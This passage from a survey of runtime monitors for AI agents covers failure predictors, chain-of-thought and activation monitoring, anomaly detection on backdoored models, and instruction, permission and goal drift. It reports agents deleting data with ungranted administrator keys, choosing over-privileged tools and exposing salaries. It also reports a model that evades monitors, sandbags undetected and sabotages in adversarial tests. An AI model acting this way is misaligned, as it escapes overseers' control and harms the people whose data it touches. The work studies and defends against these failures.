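The judge did very badly, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. To predict failure within three steps, a monitor also has to predict that the run will end within three steps. PrefixGuard could learn how runs usually end from thousands of examples, and the judge could not. On SkillsBench and TerminalBench, where most runs fail, a monitor could beat PrefixGuard just by predicting exactly when each run would end.

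Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget is better evidence for PrefixGuard. A detector that only recognized when a run was about to end would also raise false alarms near the end of successful runs. PrefixGuard caught 96% of TerminalBench failures at a horizon of 3 with false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, so it must distinguish failing runs from successful ones.

### Small state machines that explain an alarm

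An alarm from a recurrent network gives an engineer a number but no reason for the alarm, so Huang and colleagues also build a small state machine. Each event moves the run from one state to another, and each state has its own risk of failure.

They start with a tree of every event history in the training data and merge histories that have similar failure rates. Two histories can share a state if their failure rates r₁ and r₂ satisfy

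|r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times each history occurred, and if the histories that continue from them pass the same test. Suppose failure follows one history in 30% of cases and another in 50%. If each occurred 100 times, the limit is 0.27 and they can merge. If each occurred 1,000 times, the limit is 0.09 and they stay apart.

The resulting machines had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept 90.9% of the recurrent network's AUPRC. In one pair of runs, two agents tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone and began with the same diagnosis. One switched the phone from 2G to a faster network, which solved the problem. The other repeated repairs without changing the network, entered a state with a 97% risk of failure at step 13, and gave up at step 20. The engineer can see where the two runs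 diverged and read the log from there.

The state machine can also incorporate rules. When Huang and colleagues added a rule that an agent should read data between any two changes, AUPRC on τ²-Bench rose from 0.46 to 0.51. In one state with an overall risk of 14%, the risk was 10% for runs that had followed the rule and 31% for runs that had broken it.

### Other ways to learn from failures

PrefixGuard learns to predict when a run is likely to fail, but its labels don't identify the mistake. Other monitors use different labels. Zhang and colleagues, who built AFTraj-2K, train on the step that decided each failure, and Liu and colleagues train on faults planted at known positions. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the final outcome.

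| Monitor | What it reports | What runs at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Risk of failure within H steps | A small recurrent network |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alarm, faulty step and responsible agent | A language model with 7 billion parameters |
| Baidya and colleagues | Risk of eventual failure | A 0.6-billion-parameter text encoder and small networks |
| Liu and colleagues | Verdict and first faulty step | A language model with 4 billion parameters |

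Zhang and colleagues trained AgentForesight-7B to read a run after each step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. The alarm should come at the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. When they trained the model in a single stage, it learned to call every partial run safe. They therefore started with pairs of partial runs that differ by one step. One ends just before the decisive error, and the model should let it continue. The other ends just after the error, and the model should raise an alarm. A second stage rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent, with partial credit for near misses.

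On held-out runs from AFTraj-2K, AgentForesight-7B had an F1 of 0.66, counting only alarms that named the exact step. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 0.47. The gap was smaller on open-ended tasks such as web research, at 0.49 against 0.42. The difference in false alarms matters more in practice. AgentForesight-7B interrupted 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both rates could be higher on ordinary runs, which haven't been filtered for flaws.

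To locate the evidence of failure, Baidya and colleagues had three language models read failed runs and conversations from five datasets and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. The models gave only 5–11% of turns a high rating, and the first of these came 59–84% of the way through on average. If mistakes typically occur early, as Wang and colleagues found, clear evidence of them may not appear until much later.

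The usual method gives every prefix of a failed run the same label, although most turns contain no evidence of failure. Baidya and colleagues add a model that learns which turns matter. It gives each turn k a risk s_k and a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the outcome of the whole run from

r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_T s_T

Suppose four turns have risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Their plain average is about 0.33. With learned weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1, r is 0.75, because the risky third turn gets most of the weight. The true weights depend on the whole run, so a second network estimates them while a new run is still in progress.

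On the two datasets with agents, AppWorld (simulated apps) and ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation), the monitor's best accuracy was 79% and 94%, respectively. The best judge models reached 79% and 97%, but the trained monitor offered better trade-offs between accuracy and early warning. Checking 1,000 steps on AppWorld would cost about 2.5 cents with the monitor, compared with $30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each decision took 0.11 seconds instead of 3.5. Like Huang and colleagues, Baidya and colleagues have not tested their monitor on unseen agents or measured whether stepping in after an alarm improves results.

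**Locating the step to return to.** Liu and colleagues built TrajAD, a monitor that identifies the step an agent should resume from. They took 31,742 fault-free runs, planted a fault in a copy of each, and had a language model continue the altered run. The faults were wrong reasoning or actions, redundant steps, and continuing when the agent should have stopped. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a single graphics processor.

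Training raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, from 0.70 to 0.82. The trained model found the faulty step and described the fault roughly correctly in 54% of cases, up from 6% before training. Liu and colleagues require the description because models could often guess the step number without identifying the fault. On household tasks left out of the training data, macro-F1 was still 0.83, but the model located only 38% of the faults.

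These figures are too low for automatic rollback. If TrajAD marks a step after the real fault, the resumed run still contains the fault, and if it marks a step well before the fault, the agent repeats correct work. Liu and colleagues propose rollback but do not measure how often a resumed run succeeds. They also evaluate the model on completed runs, which give it more evidence than it would have just after a fault.

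### Forecasting where a run may lead

Some actions are dangerous only because of what comes later. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a graphics program that depends on a specific driver and later plans to update that driver for a different task. The update looks routine but would break the earlier set-up.

Their monitor, Vanguard, works in two stages. It first writes a short forecast of how the run may continue, and then judges whether the run is safe from both the steps so far and the forecast. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 75,180 prefixes of simulated runs, which GPT-5.5 labelled as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. A forecast S_k earns a reward of

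reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what happened + λ × usefulness for the verdict

with λ = 0.5 in the final version. Usefulness is the average reward that the verdicts based on that forecast earn, mostly for being correct.

With the monitor, the harmful behaviour went ahead in an average of 7% of test runs across four safety benchmarks, compared with 40% without a monitor and an average of 23% with six other defences. Agents completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks with or without the monitor.

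The premise is that a forecast improves the verdict, although the forecast adds no new evidence. Vanguard writes it from the same prefix that it then judges, so

P(outcome | prefix, forecast) = P(outcome | prefix)

A forecast can only help the model work out consequences that the first part of the run already implies. It can also repeat the agent's mistake. In the storage clean-up, a monitor that relied on the agent's note about the "exports" folder would forecast that the agent will delete old backups, and the deletion would look safe. A false forecast of harm in a healthy run would block useful work.

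Xiong and colleagues tested versions of the monitor on three of the benchmarks:

| What the judging stage receives | Average attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's own forecast | 7.2% | 68% |
| No forecast | 12.3% | 56% |
| A summary of what really happened | 5.2% | 68% |
| A forecast from a version rewarded only for similarity | 14.5% | 35% |

Errors in Vanguard's forecasts seem to do little harm on average, since even a perfect forecast would reduce attack success by only two percentage points. But in the last row, the monitor with forecasts does worse than the one without. Its training also affected how it judges, so the forecasts may not be the only cause of the worse result.

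None of these versions receives a deliberately wrong forecast. A direct test would give the judging stage a forecast from a different run and count how often the verdict changes. The closest evidence comes from limiting Vanguard to the first quarter of each run, where it has less to base a forecast on. Attack success rose to 28%. On LPS-Bench, which tests planning by agents that operate computers, attack success was 50%, compared with 33% for Qwen3Guard, a monitor that makes no forecast. Forecasts therefore appear least reliable at the start of a run, when an early warning would be most useful.

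### Predicting failure and predicting harm

Vanguard learns from labels for harm, while the other monitors learn mainly from whether the agent did its task properly. Zhang and colleagues call a run "safe" if it succeeded without a decisive error, so a "safe" run can still do damage.

Huang and colleagues measured part of this gap in 359 customer-service runs in a simulated shop. They checked each run against five rules, including limits on which orders an agent may change and where it may send a refund.

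| Outcome of the task | Runs | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 265 | 21 (8%) |
| Failure | 94 | 19 (20%) |

Failed runs broke rules more often than successful ones, so a prediction of failure is some evidence that a run will break a rule. But even a perfect failure monitor, which flagged all 94 failures and no successes, would catch only 19 of the 40 runs that broke a rule, and its other 75 alarms would be on runs that broke none. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the monitor is trained to treat the 21 successful runs that broke a rule as healthy.

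The true gap may be larger, because Huang and colleagues chose the rules after inspecting failed runs and could have overlooked damage that occurs mainly in successful ones. The shop's software also missed violations in five of the 21 successful runs, accepting every action even though the agent had broken the written policy.

In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots and return another item, and cared more about the exchange. One agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Another processed the exchange first and then the return. Both broke the rule on order status, but only the first failed the task.

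The agent in the storage clean-up could also have completed its task if it had gone on to find and delete the old "exports" folder, but the customers' data would still be gone. A failure monitor would have learned to treat such a run as healthy. A rule against using keys that the engineer had not granted would have flagged the run whether or not the task succeeded.

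## Reading an agent's reasoning and internal activations

Telemetry records what an agent did but seldom why. A monitor with access to the model can also use its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, and its activations, which are its internal numbers. The activations include the hidden states that Yeh and colleagues used to find faulty steps. A company can see both if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but if it rents a model from a provider, it usually can't see the activations and may get only a summary of the reasoning.

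### Reading the reasoning with the actions

An agent writes its reasoning before it acts, so a monitor can catch a plan before the agent carries it out. In the storage clean-up, the agent wrote at 10:00 that another team's "exports" was the missing folder. A judge model that read this note alongside the search result could have flagged it 32 minutes before the deletion. The call that deleted the folder looked like dozens of earlier calls, and only the reasoning showed that the agent had guessed which folder to delete.

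The judge needs to see the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. An agent may write that it could use an administrator's key and then decide against it, and a monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions of keys would raise a false alarm. An agent may also describe a sound plan and then delete a different folder from the one it named.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces tests of how much a monitor can learn from an agent's reasoning. It says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Investigators can also use the reasoning after an incident, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

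### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors full internal runs of Astra and similar models, including their chains of thought. It has added a parallel system for outside customers, which covers every use of Astra with tools and uses significant computing power.

The overview doesn't give the monitors' recall, their false-alarm rate or the delay between a bad step and an alarm. Without the recall, it is hard to tell whether a fall in flags means less misbehaviour or more missed cases. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, Sol would have received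 80 flags. Astra's 40 flags could then mean 50 cases at the same recall, or 100 cases at a recall of 40%. The second possibility is a concern because OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra stays within its authority more often, so part of the fall in flags probably reflects better behaviour.

### Why the text may leave things out

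A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its next action, because part of the computation happens in its activations. For a simple action, the model may need no written reasoning at all. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reason isn't the one that produced the action.

The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of the problem, which is that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, so the decrease doesn't seem to come only from Astra writing less.

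OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where testers pushed it to evade monitoring. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write out its work on harder ones. This is only partly reassuring for long-running agents, because some harmful actions, such as deleting a folder, take little reasoning.

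The importance of the adversarial results is open to dispute. OpenAI points out that they come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour that training failed to prevent, and a low overall rate of misbehaviour doesn't indicate how easy the remaining cases would be to detect.

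Changes in how developers build models could make their reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's reported use of looped Transformers in Astra. These models pass internal values through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation without writing more text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

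### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one, a developer runs an agent on many tasks, saves the activations at the end of each action and labels each run as a success or a failure. The developer then fits a logistic regression:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the estimated chance of failure is 65%. Scoring each new step takes one such calculation.

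Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop failing runs early and save computing power. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two environments: TextCraft, where the agent crafts an item from recipes, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a request. Each combination of model and environment had 800 runs, with four or eight attempts at each task. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds and scored each run with a probe that had not been trained on that run's task.

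On TextCraft, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.81 for Qwen3 1.7B after one round. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3 1.7B started at 0.59 and rose to 0.90 by the third round, while the probe for Llama 3.2 3B stayed near chance for two rounds. A comparison monitor that used only external signs, such as error messages, text length and the model's confidence in its words, was barely better than chance in the first round. It became informative around the third or fourth round, by which time more than a third of the runs had ended.

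Ruan and colleagues then combined the six checks into a rule for stopping runs. If two checks each stop 2% of the runs that would have succeeded, together they stop between 2% and 4%, depending on how many of the same runs they both stop. They therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most text while keeping the combined false-alarm rate under a set limit.

| Environment and model | Text saved, 10% budget | Text saved, 5% budget |
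|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3 1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

With a 5% budget, the outside signs alone saved only 9.9% of the text for Qwen3 1.7B on WebShop. Adding them to the probe did not improve on the probe alone in any of the six combinations.

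A strict limit on false alarms takes a lot of data to verify. To be 95% confident that the rule stops no more than 1% of good runs, an operator needs to test it on 299 fresh successful runs and find that it stops none of them.

### Whether the early signal is about the run

A probe could predict failure after one round because the agent has already gone wrong, or because the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every attempt gets the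 same score, so it can't help anyone decide whether to stop a particular run.

The researchers therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same model. They trained probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. Over the first ten turns, the average AUROC within tasks was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The probing method worked, since it identified the software project an agent was working on with an AUROC of up to 1.00. With this much data, an AUROC above about 0.55 is unlikely for Laguna, but the experiment could have missed a weaker signal.

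Ruan and colleagues calculated their AUROC over runs of different tasks pooled together. They kept each task out of its own probe's training data, so the probe could not memorise that task, but it could still learn what hard tasks look like in general. Part of the early signal may therefore reflect task difficulty. Difficulty may not explain all of it, because their models are small and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that failures are easier to predict in weak agents. Across 17 models, a monitor of outside behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues ran repeated attempts at the same tasks, so it is possible to recalculate their AUROC within each task, which would settle the question for their models.

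A difficulty signal can still save computing power by ending attempts at tasks the agent almost never completes. But in simulations with a fixed computing budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved more tasks by choosing which tasks to attempt than by stopping runs early. Stopping runs began to help only when a monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, and the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds apply to saving computing power, and a less accurate monitor might still be worth having if it guards against a serious harm.

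In the Laguna runs, three simple telemetry measures of run length predicted failure across all tasks better than the best probe did, by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC. Dubey, however, concedes that activations beat telemetry for anyone who has the model's weights, citing Ruan and colleagues. In the Laguna runs, neither the length measures nor the probe could tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Dubey's own monitor did little better on another collection of coding runs, with an AUROC within tasks of 0.55 to 0.57 late in the run. For one group of agents, an outside monitor's AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, as more evidence became available.

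*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) offers a fairer way to compare probes with text monitors. It tests three ways of predicting whether an agent's next message will leak a secret, all on the same messages: a probe, a language model that reads the transcript, and a simple text classifier. The probe and the classifier learn from the same labelled examples, so unequal training can't explain a difference between them. The study compares each message only with others from the same scenario and round, which removes the effect of difficulty. In Ruan and colleagues' comparison, the outside monitor had only five measurements, so the probe's advantage doesn't prove that the activations contained anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

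Long reasoning may also weaken probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to write, whether it would answer correctly. In one setting, when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used a high level of reasoning, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. The information was still there, but a weighted sum of the activations could no longer pick it up. On a related task, though, the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear probe.

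### Looking for unusual internal reasons

A probe can detect only the kinds of failure that someone has labelled. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal to flag an output that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the output looks normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, introduced the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model has internally but doesn't include in its output.

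ARC's example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to be there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The detector would first find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations lead to the prediction on trusted examples. On a new input x*, it would take the deviation from the model's usual output,

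f(x*) − E[f]

and work out how much of it the normal explanation accounts for. A large unexplained part would raise an alarm.

This differs from looking for unusual inputs. An ideal detector would not flag the workbook with 400 sheets, because the agent handles it in the normal way even though it is unusual. The detector would flag a routine-looking report that "the clean-up is complete" if the agent wrote it because it expected those words to end the task, but not if the agent wrote it because the last listing showed no old backups.

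Nobody has built that detector. When ARC proposed it, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. On its website, ARC still describes its current work as theoretical research on how to produce such explanations. Researchers have run experiments with cruder substitutes, most of which look for statistical outliers in the activations. The failures of these substitutes are therefore stronger evidence against the substitutes than against ARC's original idea.

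### Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a question contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. Anomaly detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to pick out uses of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The table gives the AUROC for four of the ten tasks, averaged over detectors.

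| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but no detector worked across all tasks and both models. A distribution mismatch may explain the poor result on city populations, since the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. However, the detectors still worked on Mistral despite this mismatch. On sentiment, the models had clearly learned the faulty rule, but the average detector performed at about chance.

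Earlier experiments had used one name for each behaviour. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task but one, so the earlier detectors had probably learned to recognise the name. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Scores for three kinds of activation-based detector had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so running several of them adds little protection over running one.

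*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to get a more independent signal by measuring how well a set of trusted examples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input, instead of analysing the activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for mismatches in the activations. It tests its detector on eight models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The detector scored 0.40 to 0.85 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. In all eight models, the trigger stood out clearly from harmless inputs.

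Backdoors are convenient for testing anomaly detectors because researchers know which inputs should set off an alarm. An agent that gradually misunderstands its task may not show the sharp internal change that a backdoor can cause. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoors in robots, also points out that a new task can shift the measurements harmlessly, while a robot with a malicious goal may make only plausible movements towards the wrong object.

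### Access, lead time and cost

| | Chain of thought | Activation probe | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The full reasoning text | Activations and labelled runs | Activations or weights, and trusted examples |
| Possible lead time | From the moment the agent writes down its plan | From the first round, but the early signal may be task difficulty | Before the harness carries out the action, in principle |
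| Cost of a check | Usually a language model call | One small calculation, plus collecting the activations | Small for outlier scores; unknown for ARC's full method |
| What would make it stop working | The model leaves its plan out of the text or reasons without text | A new model, new tasks or a signal that is no longer linear | Bad behaviour among the trusted examples, or normal and abnormal reasons that look alike inside the model |

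A company that rents its model must mostly choose between monitoring the reasoning text and relying on the provider's monitoring. OpenAI's system for Astra gives customers some protection they couldn't build themselves, but they need to know its recall and delay before they rely on it to catch an irreversible action.

A developer with full access has good reason to combine the methods, since a model's activations might still contain signs of a plan it leaves out of its text. OpenAI similarly concluded from Astra that it needs ways of checking a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. But the evidence for probes as live monitors comes mainly from small models and short tasks. Ruan and colleagues collected activations by replaying saved runs and didn't measure the delay or overhead in live use. They also warn that although probes take little computation, the operator has to refit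 them and reset the thresholds with new labelled runs when conditions change.

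## Drift in instructions, permissions and trust

An agent can do competent work and still go beyond what anyone asked for or allowed. In instruction drift, the agent stops following an earlier instruction. For example, a user says "ask me before you delete any email", and an hour later the agent deletes emails without asking. In permission drift, the agent uses access that nobody granted for that purpose, like the administrator's key in the storage clean-up. In trust drift, people or other agents rely on the agent more without new evidence that they should. For example, an engineer might let the agent delete files unsupervised because it has read files for months without trouble.

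Authority drift occurs when what an agent does, or what others trust it to do, grows beyond what someone explicitly authorized. Permission drift and trust drift are both forms of it. Instruction drift often leads to authority drift, because an agent that loses track of a prohibition acts as if it had permission.

### How agents lose hold of an instruction

An instruction can stop working because it has disappeared from the agent's context, or because the agent no longer applies it even though it is still there. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls the first "commitment drift" and the second "binding drift", and points out that they need different repairs.

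Instructions can disappear when a harness summarises a long context to save space. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that summaries can silently drop an operator's own rules, such as "never change the reporting database on a Friday", while keeping more general safety norms. The harness can easily prevent this by storing the rules separately and adding them back word for word, but only if someone has written them down.

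Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied instructions that remain in the context. They built 103 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and file management. In each, a user sets a task with a safety rule, talks to the agent about other things, and then asks it to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of the conversation in between and whether the user repeated the rule. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

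| Conversation in between | User repeats the rule | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 76.3% | 12.4% |

GPT-5.5 could follow the rule after a long conversation and find it in a short one. It had trouble only when it had to find the rule in a long conversation. Under those conditions, the other six models completed 8.9% to 31.1% of tasks unsafely. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than an agent accumulates over hours of work, and the study doesn't show whether the problem gets worse beyond that length.

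The risk of at least one violation grows as an agent resumes more tasks. With an independent 12.4% risk each time, the chance of at least one violation in ten attempts is 73%. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation eventually becomes certain even if the attempts aren't independent, provided the risk never falls below some fixed level. Experiments can't establish that this condition holds for a real agent. The 12.4% is also an average, so the risk may be close to zero for some tasks and very high for others.

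Repeating the specific rule helps much more than a general reminder. For the small model Qwen3.5 4B, a reminder in the prompt reduced unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%. The rate fell to 4.3% when Shen and colleagues had a language model store each rule as the user stated it and restore the relevant ones when the task resumed. It fell to 1.9% when they also added a program that checked each action against the rules before it took effect. With both measures, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs and completed more tasks safely than before.

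Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes a test in which 12 models received a set of formatting rules during a simulated debugging session and were later asked for a long report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. This gap appeared in three of the four models for which Gamage had data on each rule. Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules.

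An operator who checked only for the incident number would conclude that the agent still followed its instructions. But breaking a ban on bullet points is weak evidence that an agent would break a ban on disclosing passwords, and a request for a long report makes bullet points more likely. The models also read the rules from a file, and they may treat those rules as less binding than instructions from the operator.

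### Experiments on goal drift

An agent can also drift from its whole goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news articles then favoured the other goal without ever telling the agent to change. The drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a baseline run and in a run under pressure:

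drift = share in baseline run − share under pressure

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The agents, which used models from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was to make a profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to keep emissions low. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every case. With the more forceful wording, the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

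Newer models resist this kind of pressure but can pick up drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, and every newer model stayed on its goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. They then had these models take over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An operator who replaces a failing agent with a better model mid-run should therefore not assume that the new model will correct the drift.

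In a variant of the experiment, the agents had to minimise emissions for a time and then return to maximising profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the shares left over from the earlier phase. Arike and colleagues call this drift through inaction, and a monitor that checks only new purchases would miss it.

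Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. If an agent's instructions need correcting, restarting the agent with a fresh context may be safer than editing them during the run. However, the evidence comes mostly from ten simulated runs per setting, and a second simulation, set in a hospital, suggested that the effects depend heavily on the environment.

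### A log of granted, needed and used access

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program uses only the authority it needs for its present function. An operator can apply it to an agent by recording three things at each step: the access someone granted (G), the access the task needs (N) and the access the agent used (U). Two comparisons then give warnings:

- U − G is access that the agent used without permission.
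- U − N is access that the agent used without needing it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to tell an outside consultant how many people work in each department. The company has 400 employees, and the staff directory doesn't list a department for 12 of them.

| Step | Granted | Needed | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count staff | Read the directory | Everyone's department | Everyone's department |
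| 2. Fill in the gaps | Read payroll, for the monthly pay run | 12 departments | The full payroll table, with 400 salaries |
| 3. Save the work | Write to the project folder | Department totals | The full table |
| 4. Send the result | Share project files with the consultant | One file of totals | The whole folder |

The consultant can now read everyone's salary, even though each step looks acceptable on its own. The agent reads payroll every month and normally saves its work in the project folder, and the company asked it to share the result. If the log records only that the agent may read payroll, U − G is empty at every step. U − N contains the salaries from step 2 onwards, two steps before the disclosure.

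If the log records the purpose of each grant, step 2 counts as access that nobody granted for this task. If the harness also labels any file made from payroll data as containing salaries, a simple rule can stop the agent from sharing the folder at step 4.

Deciding what access a task needs is the hard part. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) assigns each task a "sufficient-authority envelope" and, during training, penalises an agent only for exceeding it. A company could estimate the envelope from the access that earlier successful runs of the same task used. Flagging anything outside that estimate would catch some legitimate but unusual needs, so a flag is a better reason to ask a question than to block the agent.

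Agents often take more access than they need, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a less powerful tool was available and sufficient. Most chose the more powerful one at a noticeable rate, although Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. The rate rose substantially after tool failures. The agent in the storage clean-up also turned to the administrator's key after its own key had failed. A monitor should therefore examine access more closely after an error. *FORTIS* (2026) found that some agents treat a missing optional feature in one tool as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it.

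*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its level of privilege made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool too early, but often only delayed the choice, particularly after a failure. Labels worked more consistently when combined with an explicit instruction to use the least privilege.

A statistical monitor can catch some permission drift from telemetry even when nobody has recorded what the agent is allowed to do. In ATBench, Dubey's accumulating monitor caught 50.8% of over-privileged runs, 47.3% of runs in which the agent failed to validate a tool's output, and 3.8% of runs with inaccurate information. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.457 on the same collection, slightly worse than chance. ATBench doesn't mark the step at which each run became unsafe, so the results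 don't establish whether the alarms came in time.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes drift in a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured.

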